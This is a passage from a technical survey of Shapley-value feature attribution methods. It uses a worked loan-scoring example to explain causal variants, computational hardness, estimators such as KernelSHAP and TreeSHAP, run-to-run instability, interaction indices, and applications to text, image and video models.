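Heskes and colleagues also show that the asymmetric method is sensitive to the assumed order. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent coin flips differ. When they do, each flip gets an attribution of 1/4. If we assume that the first flip comes before the second but doesn't affect it, the asymmetric method gives 0 to the first and 1/2 to the second. The causal rule, averaged over all orders, still gives 1/4 to each.

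Researchers have not settled on a causal method either. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises all of these approaches with one small example, in which feature 1 affects feature 2 and both affect the output. The marginal rule leaves out feature 1's effect through feature 2. The conditional rule lets knowledge of feature 2 change the value of feature 1, against the direction of causation. The causal rule sets feature 2 to a value it may have taken only because of feature 1, without setting feature 1. The asymmetric method always reveals feature 1 before feature 2, so feature 1 gets no credit for their joint effect.

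Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the causal map, rather than each feature, as a player. They argue that only this method meets four requirements, including credit for joint effects and for the part of a feature that other features do not determine. But they chose those requirements, and a user who prefers different ones may choose a different method. DAG-SHAP also needs a full causal map of the features, which is more than Heskes and colleagues require.

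Even a correct causal map of the features does not show what causes the outcome the model predicts. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that changing an input changes the model's average output if and only if that input is a direct cause of the outcome. They assume that the model matches the true probabilities, no relevant variable is missing, no input is an effect of the outcome, and the pattern of dependence in the data reflects the causal structure exactly.

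The lender's data cannot meet these conditions. Suppose again that the outcome is exactly 40a + 20ab. Then f and g both predict it perfectly for every applicant, but changing income affects only f and changing home ownership affects only g, so at most one of them can be right about the direct causes.

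## Computing Shapley values, and the error in the estimates

An exact Shapley value generally depends on v for every coalition, whichever rule fills in the missing inputs. The loan applicant's three features form eight coalitions. Each extra feature doubles the number, so ten features form 1,024 coalitions, 20 form about a million and 30 form about a billion. The marginal rule also requires running the model once for every case in the background data for each coalition. For most models with more than about 15 features, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of coalitions.

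### Models that allow an exact answer

The structure of some models lets us compute Shapley values without going through the coalitions one by one. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the features are independent, we can compute a model's Shapley values quickly if and only if we can compute its average output quickly.

The loan model shows how this works, if we leave out home ownership. Suppose applicants had a 75% chance of a high income and a 75% chance of savings, instead of 50% for each. The average score would be 40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.75² = 41.25. Four times this is 165, the sum of our applicant's four coalition values (25, 50, 30 and 60). Other probabilities give other weighted sums, in which large coalitions count for more or less. With n features, we can work out the total value of the coalitions of each size from n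 + 1 such averages. To get one feature's Shapley value, we do this for the remaining features twice, once with the feature present and once with it absent.

The average output of a linear regression or a decision tree is easy to compute when the features are independent, so the Shapley values are too. At about the same time, Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved a similar result for a class of logical circuits. But Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and nobody knows a method that always does that quickly.

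The result for logistic regression may seem surprising, because the model only adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. An analyst who explains the total instead of the probability can use the simple formula for linear models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) similarly finds that, for models that add up a separate function of each feature, the difficulty of computing SHAP values depends on whether the model predicts a number or a class.

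The conditional rule is harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when the conditional averages come directly from a file of past cases, computing the values is #P-hard, even for decision trees. For the marginal rule, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact values are tractable for linear models, collections of trees and tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays that can represent more complicated functions. The computation also divides well among parallel processors.

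Marzouk and colleagues also studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. Limiting the number of layers does not make the problem easy, but limiting their width does. Most networks in use are wide and not binarized, so this result is of little help with them. All these hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, and they don't rule out good estimates.

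### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator averages each feature's changes in v over a random sample of orders, instead of over every order.

For the loan applicant, income gets 25 points in half the orders and 30 in the other half. Averaging over 100 random orders gives an estimate of income's Shapley value with a standard error of 0.25 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

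Following each order with its reverse gives a much better estimate here. Income gets 25 points in one order and 30 in the other, so a single pair averages exactly 27.5. One pair is enough because the loan model has no interaction among more than two features. Income comes after savings in one order of each pair, and whatever it gains there it loses in the other.

However, sampling orders makes poor use of each evaluation. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) points out that each value of v helps to estimate the Shapley values of at most two features, the one just revealed and the one revealed next.

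### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced, uses every evaluation for every feature. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs for different coalitions, but it gives a coalition of s features out of n the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

where "n choose s" is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the linear model must match v exactly in both cases. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

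We can check this on the loan data. With three features, all six partial coalitions have weight 1/3, so this is an ordinary regression with two constraints. The linear model's intercept must be 25, and its three coefficients must add up to 35. This table shows how well the coefficients 27.5, 7.5 and 0 fit.

| Known features | v | Linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
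| Savings | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| Home | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Income, savings | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Income, home | 50 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| Savings, home | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 |

The squared errors add up to 25. Moving t points from any feature to any other raises the total by 4t². No other split of the 35 points fits as well, so the regression returns the Shapley values.

With more features, the weights are very unequal. Among ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. KernelSHAP then samples coalitions, choosing those with large weights more often, and solves the regression on the sample. The estimates approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows to include every coalition.

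### Better estimates from the same number of evaluations

The most effective improvement to KernelSHAP is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. On the loan data, v is 50 when we know only income and 30 when we know only savings and home ownership. The regression divides 35 points between the two sides, and it fits best when their shares also differ by 20, so income gets 27.5. A second pair, home ownership against income and savings, gives home ownership zero and leaves 7.5 for savings. These four coalitions give the exact Shapley values.

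Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP always gives the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Shapley values depend only on the difference in v between each coalition and its complement, so anything that raises v equally for both has no effect on the attributions, and pairing removes it from the estimate.

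In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more. Their main contribution is a different way to choose the coalitions. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 100 features, it is 25 times as likely to draw a coalition of one as a coalition of 50. Their method, Leverage SHAP, makes every size equally likely. They based this choice on leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters to a regression.

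The number of evaluations Leverage SHAP needs for a nearly optimal regression provably grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error in the Shapley values also depends on the model, and is larger when an additive formula fits v badly. In tests on eight data sets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP package. On a data set about communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Even the last figure corresponds to a typical error about 12% as large as the attributions.

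*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. Its method, Regression MSR, has three steps.

1. Fit a model, such as a collection of decision trees, that predicts v from which features are known.
2. Compute this model's Shapley values exactly, which is fast for trees.
3. Use sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the remaining errors, and add them on.

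By additivity, the two parts together estimate the Shapley values of v. The third step uses a simple estimator that compares coalitions with and without each feature. This estimator is noisy when applied directly to v, because its error depends on the size of the values, not just the differences between them. If every loan score were 1,000 points higher, the Shapley values would stay the same, but these estimates would be far less reliable. The estimator works well in the third step when the leftover errors are small.

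With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's average error was 11 times lower than that of sampling orders, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The gain varied greatly between data sets. On NHANES, a health survey, the error was about 280 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but the model being explained was a random forest, which trees can approximate well. On a data set with independent features, the model was also a random forest, but the error was only about a tenth lower.

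OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees only to find the important interactions, then fits a regression that omits the terms that pairing would cancel. This table shows mean squared errors with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The errors are comparable only within a column, because the models' outputs are on different scales.

| Estimator | Text classifier (14 features) | Image classifier (16) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
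|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight data sets. Its error was about a quarter of Regression MSR's on NHANES and Crime, and about one-seventieth on a cancer data set with 30 features. Regression MSR did slightly better on the text and image classifiers.

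### Methods for trees and neural networks

For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions altogether. Lundberg and colleagues developed it in two versions, which answer different questions.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP applies the marginal rule. It compares the case with one background case at a time and works out, for each leaf of a tree, which coalitions lead there. Suppose the loan model is a tree that checks income and then savings, and the background case is someone with neither. A mixture of the two people reaches the 60-point leaf only if both income and savings come from our applicant, so each gets 30 points. It reaches the 40-point leaf only if income comes from our applicant and savings do not, which adds 20 points to income and takes 20 from savings. The totals are 50 and 10, the same as under the zero baseline. TreeSHAP repeats this for every background case and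 averages the results, so its running time grows with the size of the background data.

The path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This is fast, but it matches neither the marginal nor the conditional rule.

Suppose a third of applicants have a high income and savings, a third have only a high income, and a third have only savings. A model outputs 1 for applicants with both and 0 for everyone else. The two features are interchangeable in both the model and the data, so the marginal and conditional rules both give each feature a Shapley value of 1/3 for an applicant with both. Suppose the model is a tree that splits on income first. If we know only that the applicant has savings, the path-dependent version gives the high-income branch a weight of 2/3,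 so v is 2/3. If we know only that the applicant has a high income, v is 1/2, because half the training cases in that branch have savings. The resulting Shapley values are 1/4 for income and 5/12 for savings. If the tree splits on savings first, these values swap, although both trees give the same output for every input.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also give an example in which the published algorithm fails to compute the conditional values. Their hardness result implies that no fast algorithm can compute these values exactly for all trees and datasets, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. A report that gives the method only as "TreeSHAP" therefore doesn't identify which version produced the numbers.

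For neural networks, Deep SHAP works backwards from the output. It divides credit among the inputs to each small component of the network, expresses each share as a rate per unit of change in that input, and multiplies the rates together through the layers. This takes far fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP, but is only approximate when the components are not linear. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs together, then multiplies their product by a third, where all three inputs equal 1 and have a baseline of zero. Deep SHAP splits the credit for the last step equally between the third input and the product, then splits the product's half equally between the first two inputs. The inputs therefore receive 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although they play the same role and their Shapley values are 1/3 each.

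The SHAP package includes kernel, tree and deep versions. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) gives typical uses of two of them: TreeSHAP for a model that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit, and Deep SHAP for a network that recognises activities from a phone's sensors.

FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a second neural network to produce the attributions. Each training step takes a case and a random coalition, adds up the second network's attributions for the known features, and compares the sum with the actual change in v. Because the coalitions are drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights, the network learns to approximate Shapley values without needing exact ones as training examples. Once trained, it explains a new case in a single pass, which suits someone with millions of predictions to explain. However, the attributions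 can be wrong for cases unlike those in training, and running the network again will not reveal the error because it gives the same answer each time.

### Why two runs can disagree

An analyst who runs SHAP twice on the same applicant may get different numbers, because three parts of the process can vary. Fixing one may not fix the others.

When software examines only a sample of the coalitions, its estimates of the Shapley values vary from one sample to the next. This error comes only from the calculation and disappears once the software examines every coalition. Comparisons of KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and their successors measure only this error, because they keep the value function fixed.

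**Background data.** Under the marginal rule, an attribution is an average over background cases, so the loan applicant's attributions depend heavily on which cases we compare her with.

| Background applicant | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, no savings | 50 | 10 |
| Low income, savings | 60 | 0 |
| High income, no savings | 0 | 20 |
| High income, savings | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27.5** | **7.5** |

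If the background is a random sample of 100 past applicants, the standard error is 2.8 points for income and 0.8 for savings, even if we examine every coalition. Sampling 100 orders with the full background gave an error of only 0.25 for income. For this model, the error for income from sampling the background is about ten times the error from sampling orders, so better sampling of coalitions would hardly help.

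Retraining a model from a different random starting point may produce a different function. The two lenders' formulas are an extreme case, because they give identical scores but different marginal attributions. Each explanation is correct for its own model, so more computation will not remove the difference.

### How much SHAP explanations change between reruns

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much these choices matter with realistic settings. They used four data sets:

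- German Credit, with 988 loan applicants and 16 features
- Diabetes, with 392 patients and 8 features
- ACS Income, with 45,960 people and 8 features
- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features

On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and two kinds of neural network. They explained predictions with KernelSHAP and with a version that samples orders, using 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. They kept the trained model fixed and ran each explanation five times with different random seeds for the background, then compared all ten pairs of runs for each person. Separately, they retrained the model with different seeds.

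KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, which is enough to cover every coalition in a data set with ten or fewer features. Three of the data sets are within that limit, so the differences between KernelSHAP's runs on them should come almost entirely from the background rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, so the sampling of coalitions also contributed to the differences there.

Hwang and colleagues compared runs using three measures. Euclidean distance measures how far the attributions moved overall, Jaccard distance measures how many of the top three features changed, and rank-biased overlap compares the whole ranking with extra weight on the top. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random attributions and rankings and used the lower end of the resulting range as a threshold. For the top three features, this threshold was so low that replacing even one of them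 exceeded it.

The explanations looked stable by Euclidean distance, since the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% in every case. But the threshold was based on attributions totalling 0.4 on every data set, which makes it a loose test for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers had serious payment trouble and most predicted probabilities are probably small.

The rankings were much less stable. For the FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks, two runs with randomly chosen backgrounds gave different sets of top three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The next table shows how often the leading feature changed for the same network. CTE ("compress then explain") picks background rows to represent the whole data set as closely as possible.

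| Data set | Two runs differ: random | Two runs differ: CTE | Five runs not unanimous: random | Five runs not unanimous: CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

On the two small data sets, the leading feature was fairly dependable. On Give Me Some Credit, two-thirds of borrowers would have seen a different main reason in at least one of five runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this happens when several features have small, similar attributions, so that slight changes reorder them. The change in ranking then exaggerates the change in the attributions, but a borrower who receives only a list of top reasons cannot tell that the features were nearly tied.

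Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. But for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they varied more when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

On German Credit and Diabetes, which have only a few hundred training cases, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two larger data sets, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A lender with little data should therefore worry first about whether retraining would produce a model that works differently.

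### What better backgrounds fixed

With CTE, the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit changed in 32.0% of comparisons, down from 42.9%, but on the two small data sets it changed slightly more often. Stratified sampling, which picks background rows from across the range of predictions, did not remove the disagreement either.

K-means, which summarises the training data with 100 typical points, made repeated runs agree closely but changed the answer. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. The typical points form a different background distribution, so the explanation compares the borrower with a different population. An analyst who checked only whether repeated runs agree would choose k-means, the worst of these methods.

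A larger background helped more reliably, though not at every step. With random rows, the FT-Transformer's set of top three features on Give Me Some Credit changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training cases reduced the share of changed sets to about zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks still differed with all 790 training cases, because KernelSHAP was sampling coalitions.

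The problem persisted under the conditional rule, because estimating it also involves random sampling. On Diabetes, the leading feature for the FT-Transformer changed in 5.2% of comparisons under the conditional rule and 7.1% under the marginal one. The problem was much worse with many features. On a heart-rhythm data set with 278 features, the leading feature changed in 34% to 38% of comparisons, and the top three changed in about 80%.

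### What to report with a SHAP explanation

Fixing the random seed makes a SHAP explanation reproducible, but not more accurate. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Their example is a German Credit applicant whom the FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
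|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, so the lender could not honestly name this applicant's three main reasons from a single run. This case is unusually bad; for the median applicant in the data, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

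The extra runs also improve the estimate. If each run examines every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 random background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500 rows. A user can also get an interval from a single such run by computing the attributions separately for each background row, as in the loan table. With 100 rows, the 95% interval for income's 27.5 points would be roughly 22 to 33.

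Such an interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of background rows. It doesn't include variation from retraining the model, or show whether the marginal rule suits the question. A report should therefore also state the value function, the number of background rows and how the analyst chose them, the number of coalitions, and which trained model the explanation describes.

For a single disputed decision, it may be possible to remove the sampling error altogether. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 borrowers, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. At that speed, examining all 65,536 coalitions for one German Credit applicant would take about ten minutes with 100 background rows, or 80 minutes with the whole training set.

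## Interactions, groups of inputs, text and images

The loan applicant's Shapley values, 27.5 points for income and 7.5 for savings, do not show that savings count only alongside a high income. Suppose another lender uses the model h = 55a + 15b − 10, in which savings add 15 points whatever the applicant's income. Her score is still 60, the average score is still 25, and her Shapley values are the same, so her explanation cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

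### Measuring an interaction between two features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on whether we know the other. For features i and j, and a coalition S of other features, the size of the interaction is

Δ = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

With nothing else known, income and savings have an interaction of 60 − 50 − 30 + 25 = 5. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages Δ over every coalition S that leaves out both features, with weights |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. Here S is either empty or contains only home ownership. Δ is 5 in each case, and each has weight 1/2, so the index is 5.

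Under the marginal rule, the interaction is 5 because we compare the applicant with the average person, who is halfway between 0 and 1 on both features. The applicant is therefore half a unit from the average on each feature, and the term 20ab in the formula for f gives an interaction of 20 × ½ × ½ = 5. With a zero baseline, the interaction is 60 − 40 − 0 + 0 = 20.

| Rule for absent features | Income and savings | Income and home ownership |
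|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 20 | 0 |
| Marginal | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | −27.5 |

A positive interaction indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, as Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) explain in *shapiq*. Under the conditional rule, income and home ownership are highly redundant because either one reveals the other, so their interaction index is far from zero even though f ignores one of them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* finds that a newer index, Shapley–Taylor, depends on the removal rule in the same way.

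### Why the newer indices disagree

The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and adds separate values for interactions. For our applicant, the single-feature values are 27.5 and 7.5, and the interaction value is 5. These add up to 40 instead of 35 because the ordinary values already include the 5 points.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores the correct total. When a user asks for scores up to pairs, each single feature's score is its effect with nothing else known, which is 25 for income and 5 for savings. Each pair's score is the average of Δ over all orders, where S contains the features that come before both members of the pair. The score for income and savings is 5, which brings the total to 35.

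*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It fits v with a formula that has a term for every feature and every pair, using KernelSHAP's weights. On the loan data this also gives 25, 5 and 5, because such a formula can match v exactly.

The methods disagree when three or more features interact and the user asks only for pairwise interactions. An example is a model that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1, with a baseline of zero.

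| Index | Each input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives each input a negative score, although no input ever lowers the output. Each score makes sense only as one term of an approximation and is misleading on its own.

An example from Tsai and colleagues shows a problem with Shapley–Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through friction. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing. It must then give each pair +0.1 to reach the correct total, which makes friction look like cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, much closer to the example's actual values of 1 and −0.1.

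The shapiq software computes all three indices, and 18 such measures exactly when there are few features. According to Muschalik and colleagues, the SHAP package has only one index for pairs, and only for tree models. However, a list of interactions soon becomes too long to read as features are added. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### Treating several features as one

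Grouping shortens the list by treating several features as a single player, which is either present or absent as a whole. Suppose we group income with home ownership and, when the group is absent, take both values from the same past applicant. The group then gets 27.5 points and savings get 7.5, under both the marginal and the conditional rule. The calculation no longer creates applicants with a high income and no home, so the model's strange behaviour on such applicants cannot distort the result. We also no longer need to divide credit between two columns that carry the same information.

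But grouping gives f and the second lender's model g identical explanations, so an applicant can't tell from the group's score whether the lender looked at her income or her house.

The choice of groups also affects the shares of features outside the group. In the model that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, each feature gets 1/2 for an applicant with both. If the form lists two guarantors separately and she has both, all three features get 1/3, so the guarantors' combined share rises to 2/3 even though the decision is the same. Banzhaf values avoid this rise because merging two features does not change their combined score.

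*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument for groups. It studies neural networks whose predictions are sums of separate contributions. To measure error, it adds a set of features to an empty input and compares the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. In the loan model with a zero baseline, adding income changes the output by 40, adding savings changes it by 0, and adding both changes it by 60. No two scores can match all three changes, and the errors always total at least 20. The Shapley values of 50 and 10 reach that minimum, as do scores of 40 and 0. If we instead give 40 to income and 20 to the pair, the error is zero.

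They prove a lower bound of this kind for a formula that adds two overlapping products, and they prove that one group per term is enough to match any polynomial exactly. In their calculations, the bound for single features grew exponentially with the number of features. However, the error is a total over all subsets, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With nine features, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 16 over 512 subsets, or about 0.03 each. The result shows that single-feature scores cannot be exact when features interact, but not that they get steadily worse as features are added.

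The groups must also match the features that interact. Sum-of-Parts therefore trains one component to choose up to 20 groups for each input and another to weight the predictions made from each group. The weighted sum becomes the prediction, so the explanation describes this new model, not the original.

### Choosing features, replacements and outputs for text and images

The columns of a table can serve as features, but for a photograph or a document the analyst has to choose them. Single pixels are usually too small to matter, so most methods use patches or regions. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and analysts may score tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Larger units need fewer model runs and are easier to read, but a score for a document doesn't show which sentence mattered.

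Software also needs a way to represent an absent word. It may delete the word, replace it with a blank or a special mask token, or block other tokens from taking in information from it through the model's attention mechanism. For images, the replacement is often black or grey. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compares word deletion, attention blocking and token substitution, and notes that each defines a different game. The choice made little practical difference in its tests, changing a score for recognising interactions by at most 0.05.

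Removing a word can reverse a text's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which becomes a complaint without "never". Suppose a classifier of film reviews scores the sentence +1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and 0 with neither. Each word gets a Shapley value of +0.5, although either word alone lowers the score. The interaction of +3 shows that the positive score comes from combining them. Tsai and colleagues found this pattern in a real classifier, in a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie". "Never" and "forgot" each counted against the film, but their interaction was +0.818.

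A classifier's output is simple to define because the classifier already gives each class a score. A long answer is text, so most methods convert it into a number as follows.

1. Run the language model on the full prompt and save its answer.
2. Remove part of the prompt.
3. Without letting the model write a new answer, record the probability it gives to each token of the saved one.
4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities.

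This average is the negative log-perplexity. It falls if the shortened prompt makes the original answer less likely. But it reflects changes in wording as well as content, so a prompt sentence that affects only the answer's phrasing can score highly. An alternative is to generate a new answer and measure its similarity to the original, though the result depends on the similarity measure.

### How ProxySPEX finds interactions in long texts

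Checking every pair or triple of words is impractical when a prompt has hundreds of them. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. It then decodes the model's outputs to identify the important interactions. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

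*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subgroups checked were also among the strongest interactions. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they build each split on earlier ones.

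1. Generate random masks, each of which keeps about half the features. For 100 features, the tests used between 1,300 and 5,300 masks.
2. Run the language model on each masked input and record the output.
3. Train a collection of boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask.
4. Convert the trees exactly into a sum of interactions, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
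5. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate the sizes of these interactions with a regression on the recorded outputs.

The conversion uses a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for each set of features T:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

The sum runs over all coalitions S. For the loan applicant under the marginal rule, the coefficients are 41.25 for the empty set, −13.75 for income, −3.75 for savings and 1.25 for the two together. A feature's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the sets T of odd size that contain it, so the value for income is −2 × −13.75 = 27.5. The interaction between income and savings is 4 × 1.25 = 5. The same coefficients therefore give Shapley values, Banzhaf values and all the interaction indices described above.

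Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and reading-comprehension passages of 256 to 512 words, on questions about Wikipedia articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and on captioned images. They measured R² on 1,000 new masks for each example. ProxySPEX matched the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions, and the gap widened with more masks.

Ordinary SHAP did worse than always predicting the average output in the earlier SPEX tests, partly because the test suits the other methods. It uses random masks that remove about half the features, while SHAP's weights favour coalitions with nearly all or nearly none of them. A high R² on such masks also measures how well a method predicts the model's output on text with half the words missing, and people don't use the model on such text.

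ProxySPEX can fail when an interaction has no weaker parts for the trees to find, as when an output depends only on whether two coin flips differ.

Interactions can help diagnose mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley", which appears twice. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle.

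On the Wikipedia questions, SPEX found more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than competing indices did. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a flat set of items, not combinations, so their labels can't fully confirm an interaction. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of data sets.

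### Video, questions and answer choices

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) used Shapley values to study six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their features were whole video frames and single words. To remove a feature, they blacked out the frame or replaced the word with blank space. They used the model's output for the letter of the correct answer as the score. They tested 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets and estimated each explanation from 5,000 coalitions.

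To compare the video, the question and the answer choices, they added up the absolute Shapley values within each part. They also hid each one completely and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives both results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint.

| Model (frames) | Share: video / question / answers | Accuracy | Change in points if hidden: video / question / answers |
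|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 (16) | 11% / 18% / 71% | 56% | −18 / +2 / −34 |
| LLaVA-Video (64) | 15% / 15% / 70% | 72% | −26 / +4 / −58 |
| LongVA (128) | 12% / 13% / 75% | 48% | −10 / −6 / −30 |
| VideoLLaMA3 (180) | 30% / 14% / 56% | 70% | −26 / −6 / −48 |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models use the video too little and that the task has become ruling out wrong choices. The small effect of hiding the question supports the second conclusion, although 4 percentage points on this data set is only two questions. The large share for the answer choices is less surprising, because a model that cannot read the choices cannot tell which letter is right.

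The shares are a poor measure of how much the model needs each input. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question have equal shares, but hiding the video lowers the score by 26 points, while hiding the question doesn't lower it at all. Neighbouring frames can replace each other, so each may get little credit even when the video as a whole is essential. Summing absolute values also adds up random errors, which could raise the share of a video with 180 frames. Treating the whole video as a single player would avoid both problems.

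The effect of hiding an input also depends on the test's format. When Pollard and Wray added ten more wrong answers to each question, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 40 points instead of 26.

Absolute values also hide whether an input pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It first records the answer a model gives without seeing the image, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana. The value of a coalition is how much closer it moves the model to that answer, so a word or image region gets a negative score if it moves the model away. The paper combines the average scores for text and image into one measure of reliance on the text.

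On a benchmark designed to expose such guesses, nine models were right 96% of the time in the tenth of cases where they relied least on text, and 15% of the time in the tenth where they relied most on it. The link between reliance on text and error is probably weaker on ordinary questions, where the guess is often correct. To reduce the computation required, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues group image patches into larger regions and train a second network to predict the Shapley values, which is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP.

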